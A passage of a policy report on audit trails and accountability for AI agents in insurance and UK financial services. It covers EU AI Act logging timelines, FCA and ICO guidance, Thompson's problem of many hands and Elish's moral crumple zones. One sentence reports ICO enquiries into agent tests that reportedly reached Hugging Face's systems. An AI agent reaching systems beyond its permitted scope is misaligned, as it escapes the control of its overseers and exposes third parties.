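These duties do not apply yet. Cooley reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, just before the original deadline of 2 August. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the logging rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* also gives 2 August 2028 as the end of the roll-out. Guides written before July, including Help Net Security's, still give August 2026 as the deadline.

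Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the delay was partly meant to let companies see the technical standards before they had to comply. The European Commission had wanted these standards by August 2025, but the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed the deadline. The Commission describes standards as "voluntary, but decisive for legal certainty", because they set out what companies should do and what authorities should check.

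The two most important drafts here are prEN 18229-1, a European draft on logging and human oversight, and ISO/IEC DIS 24970, an international draft on logging by AI systems. Neither was complete in April 2026. If the final versions require links between agents, they could close many of the gaps above without any change to the Act. If they describe only a list of timestamped events, a company could follow them and still lose the original count of exceptions.

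A company that breaks the high-risk rules can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The fine gives companies a strong incentive to keep a log, but a weaker incentive to keep a useful one, because nobody has yet settled what a useful log contains.

### What UK financial regulators expect

The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act. Its financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), applies its existing rules to AI, and on 19 October 2026 it published examples of good and poor practice. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026), the examples create no new requirements, but firms answer for all the AI they use, including systems they buy.

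According to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026), the FCA found that some firms had deployed AI before deciding how to govern it, so staff had no clear way to raise a concern. Others had no formal process for testing and approving uses of AI, which left gaps in the documentation. In the insurance case, an insurer with these gaps might never find out who approved the scopes of the three components that removed exceptions.

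The FCA also doubts that human review is enough of a safeguard. Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) reports its warning that review can become a box-ticking exercise and give firms false comfort. If a firm relies on people to keep catching a model's mistakes, the FCA wants it to consider changing the model or how it uses the model, according to Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026). These doubts fit the experiments in which reviewers missed many errors even with good displays. The FCA also encourages firms to keep an inventory of their agents, since a firm can't trace the work of an agent it doesn't know about.

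On 24 November, the FCA published separate guidance on agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms* reports that senior managers must take "reasonable steps" to understand the risks and provide effective oversight, even if another company supplies the agents. The FCA can fine firms, ban individuals from regulated work and prosecute. The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* adds that firms should prepare for customers who send their own agents, and work out what those agents may do and what the customer has consented to. To work this out reliably, a firm would need a delegation chain that starts outside its own systems.

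More specific requirements may follow. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that the FCA's rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near misses. A firm that stores only final results would not detect many near misses, such as when an agent skips a required check but happens to get the right result.

The FCA is also working with industry, other regulators and AI companies on a framework for agents in finance. It will cover agents' identity, the authority people delegate to them, how they carry out transactions and who is accountable. This is close to what the insurer's provenance graph lacked, but the FCA has not yet published details. The matter is fairly urgent. In a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, 80% of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed agents, mostly to support human decisions, though those firms may not be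 typical of the sector.

### Data protection, and agents from different organisations

The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, confirmed in October 2026 that it had made enquiries with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and AISI about recent tests and deployments of agents, some of which had reportedly reached Hugging Face's systems. The ICO wanted to know what risk assessments and safeguards the organisations had at the time. To show this, the organisations would need dated records of what their staff had decided before the tests began, as well as logs of what the agents did.

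The ICO says that an agent's autonomy does not excuse poor compliance. It also asked companies and experts how they manage the data-protection risks of agents, and plans to use the answers in future guidance and a statutory code on automated decisions. The enquiries were still under way when the ICO announced them, so they are not evidence that any of the four broke the law.

The Australian government commissioned *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* from the Gradient Institute, a research organisation. It is not government policy and recommends no laws, but it helps explain why one organisation's duty to keep records may not be enough. It sorts systems into three tiers by how much governance the agents share. The examples below apply the tiers to insurance.

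| Tier | Example | Who could require a full trail |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation governs every agent | The insurer's own components process an application | The insurer |
| Several organisations agree on rules | Brokers' agents submit applications through a shared platform | The platform, if its members agreed to this |
| No central authority | An agent collects information about a property from unknown agents online | Possibly nobody |

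The report argues that controls move further out of an organisation's reach with each tier. A law that requires the insurer to keep its own logs works well in the first tier. In the second, the organisations would also need shared identifiers to connect their logs. In the third, the insurer can record what its agent received and from which address, but may never learn who was behind it.

### The problem of many hands

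Attribution can show which components contributed to a breach, but people and companies have to pay compensation and explain themselves to regulators. Several of them may have contributed to the same breach.

In a 1980 article on public officials, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described what he called the problem of many hands. So many people contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson preferred to ask of each individual whether they helped to cause the outcome, and whether ignorance or compulsion excuses them. He rejected blaming whoever is at the top, because that holds them responsible even for things they could not have known about or changed. He also rejected blaming the whole organisation, because that gives nobody in it much reason to behave differently.

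In the insurance case, the answers would depend on what the investigation found.

| Person or company | What they controlled | What would make them responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The model's general behaviour and its documentation | The model often failed at work that the provider had presented as reliable |
| Tool supplier | The service that looks up old claims | The service returned the wrong claim |
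| Insurer, as deployer | The escalation rule, the approved scopes and the records | Nobody checked what the scopes allowed together |
| Underwriter who delegated the review | The instructions, and the choice to use the agents | The underwriter knew that the count was unreliable and relied on it anyway |
| Supervisor | The response to alerts | The supervisor had the evidence, the time and the authority to act, but did not |

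On the facts so far, the insurer looks most responsible, but it is still unclear who inside it should answer. If three managers each approved the scope of one component, in different months, each approval may have been reasonable by itself. Responsibility would then be as hard to assign among the managers as among the components, and following the approvals further up the chain would only involve more people.

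In a 2014 article, Thompson put more weight on making particular people responsible for an organisation's design before anything goes wrong. The FCA similarly considers it good practice for a senior manager to own the risks of an AI system from the design stage. An insurer could make one person responsible for the combined effect of all the components and record that person's name with the approved scopes. That person would then have a clear duty to look for breaches, though one could still happen.

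### Holding a company responsible without a trail

Someone who has been harmed often doesn't need to solve the problem of many hands. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his trip. When he brought a claim to a Canadian tribunal, the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. In 2024, the tribunal rejected this argument and held the airline responsible for the information on its website.

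Kolhe presents this as a case where the company lacked a trail showing who had configured the chatbot and who was accountable for it. That may be true, but the passenger won without one because a screenshot of the conversation was enough. The case supports keeping a record of what an AI system told a customer, but it is weak evidence that customers need the full delegation chain.

The evidence trail becomes more important when several companies are involved and each blames another. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a US federal court in 2025 allowed a product-liability claim against a chatbot company to proceed, without deciding who was at fault. Kolhe notes that Google, which had supplied the underlying model, could also be liable as the maker of a component. With agents, a court might have to determine whether a bad decision came from the model, a supplier's tool or the deployer's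 instructions, which a customer can't establish from a screenshot.

TheCityUK, an industry body for UK financial services, reports that its members want more clarity on how existing rules apply where supply chains are complex and some technology suppliers are unregulated. The FCA's answer is that the regulated firm remains responsible, which makes things simpler for customers. The firm still has to recover its losses from suppliers, so it has its own reasons to want good records from them.

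### The moral crumple zone

When something goes wrong with an automated system, the nearest human often takes the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the human operator protects the technology by absorbing the blame, despite having had little control over it.

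One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open, but a light on the control panel suggested it had closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators acted on this misleading information and made the accident worse. Many early accounts blamed them, and they did make mistakes, but someone else had designed the panel.

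A similar thing could happen to the underwriter in Kurady and colleagues' example of context collapse, who approved an application after summaries had removed four of the five important facts. A typical log would record the underwriter's name, the time and the word "approved". If the building later burned down, that log would make the underwriter look careless. A copy of the packet as it appeared on screen would show that the underwriter never received the missing facts.

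Kolhe wants every agent action to trace back to "a real human who can be held accountable". This would help investigators, but it can also create moral crumple zones, where people are blamed for failures they had little control over. The human at the end of the chain may be an underwriter who clicked "start review" and had no say in how the components worked. A delegation chain shows who authorised a task, but it does not rank people by how much blame they deserve.

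### When a trail protects the supervisor

Whether a trail protects a supervisor depends mostly on whether it also covers the conditions in which the supervisor worked.

| Question | Record that could protect the supervisor | Record that mainly moves the blame |
|---|---|---|
| What did the supervisor see? | A copy of the alert and evidence as displayed | "Reviewed", with a name and time |
| How much time was there? | The number of alerts that day, and how many people handled them | The seconds spent on this alert |
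| What could the supervisor do? | The available options, and whether a stop order worked | The supervisor's final decision |
| Did anyone raise concerns? | Warnings that the supervisor sent, and the replies | Nothing before the breach |
| Who designed the arrangement? | The people who set the scopes, alert thresholds and staffing | No names above the supervisor's |

If the trail showed only that the supervisor dismissed the alert about the missing exceptions after 40 seconds, the supervisor would look negligent. If it also showed that the supervisor had 130 alerts that day, nearly all of them false, and had twice asked for more staff, it would suggest that the managers who ignored the requests should answer for the breach.

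A trail should not protect a supervisor who was at fault. If the alert displayed all four exceptions, the supervisor had plenty of time, and the record shows a dismissal with no reason, the company is right to ask for an explanation. Cases where the evidence was available but easy to miss are harder. An investigator who already knows about the breach will find the relevant line in a long trace quickly and may wonder how anyone overlooked it. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people with a full log in front of them still approved about a third of the unsafe requests. Access to the evidence is therefore a poor test of negligence. A better test is what a typical reviewer would have noticed on that screen, which a company can estimate by showing the same screen to other reviewers who don't know the outcome.

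The law already offers some protection against moral crumple zones. The AI Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it, and the FCA's "reasonable steps" requirement applies to senior managers rather than to the person who approved the decision. In TLT's *Automated Decisions, Human Consequences* (2026), a partner at the law firm argues that insurers' boards and senior managers remain personally accountable for automated decisions. These rules help only if the records extend to boards and senior managers, because a trail that stops at the supervisor gives a regulator little evidence against anyone else.

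### Should the law require detailed trails?

The best argument for a legal duty to keep records is that companies otherwise benefit from bad ones. If the insurer never stored the original count, nobody can establish that it broke the escalation rule, so an insurer that keeps careful records may get into more trouble than one that doesn't. Kolhe adds that an agent may exist only for the length of a task, and that nobody can interview it six months later as they could an employee.

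A duty to keep records would also help people who seek compensation, but it would not give them a right to see the records. Under the AI Act, authorities can request a provider's logs. Someone affected by certain high-risk decisions can ask the deployer to explain the AI system's role, but this right does not include access to the trail. The customer in the fire example would still need a court or a regulator to obtain the record of the floor-area discrepancy.

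Opponents can point to the cost of changing every tool so that it passes on the application number, negotiating with suppliers and paying people to review what the system finds. Storage and signatures are cheap, as the measurements by Nian and colleagues and by Shah and Kathrotia suggest. A small broker would have many of the same fixed costs as a large insurer but fewer applications to spread them over.

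Privacy is a more serious objection than storage. An employer could monitor supervisors minute by minute using the same details that protect them, such as how long they spent on each alert and what was on their screens. An insurer could reduce the problem by sealing these details unless there is an investigation and forbidding their use in ordinary performance reviews.

Regulators may also use the data to watch firms more closely. National Law Review's *Agentic AI* reports that the FCA is building an agent to supervise around 9,000 small firms that report their transactions in wholesale markets. The Mills Review, which the FCA's board commissioned, warned that more monitoring should not discourage innovation or reasonable risk-taking. But automated supervision makes it more likely that someone will read the records firms must keep.

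Trails can contain trade secrets too, such as an insurer's pricing guidelines or a supplier's instructions to its model. That justifies restricting who can read a trail, but it is a poor reason not to keep one. An independent auditor could check the four exceptions and the three removals without giving the guidelines to competitors.

The most serious objection to record-keeping duties is that they can lead to paper compliance, where the records are complete but the reviews behind them are not serious. A long list of compulsory fields may make this worse, because staff learn to satisfy the list. Members of TheCityUK disagree about the remedy. Some want the FCA to publish non-binding examples, while others want further clarification only for clearly demonstrated problems.

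A short list of record-keeping duties for important decisions seems easier to defend than a duty to log everything. For an insurer, the list could cover the original inputs, anything an agent removed and why, the delegation chain, and what a human saw before approving. Regulators could test the records by choosing a closed application at random and asking the firm to reconstruct the decision within a day. An insurer that had stored only the router's count of one would fail, even if it had filled in many other fields.
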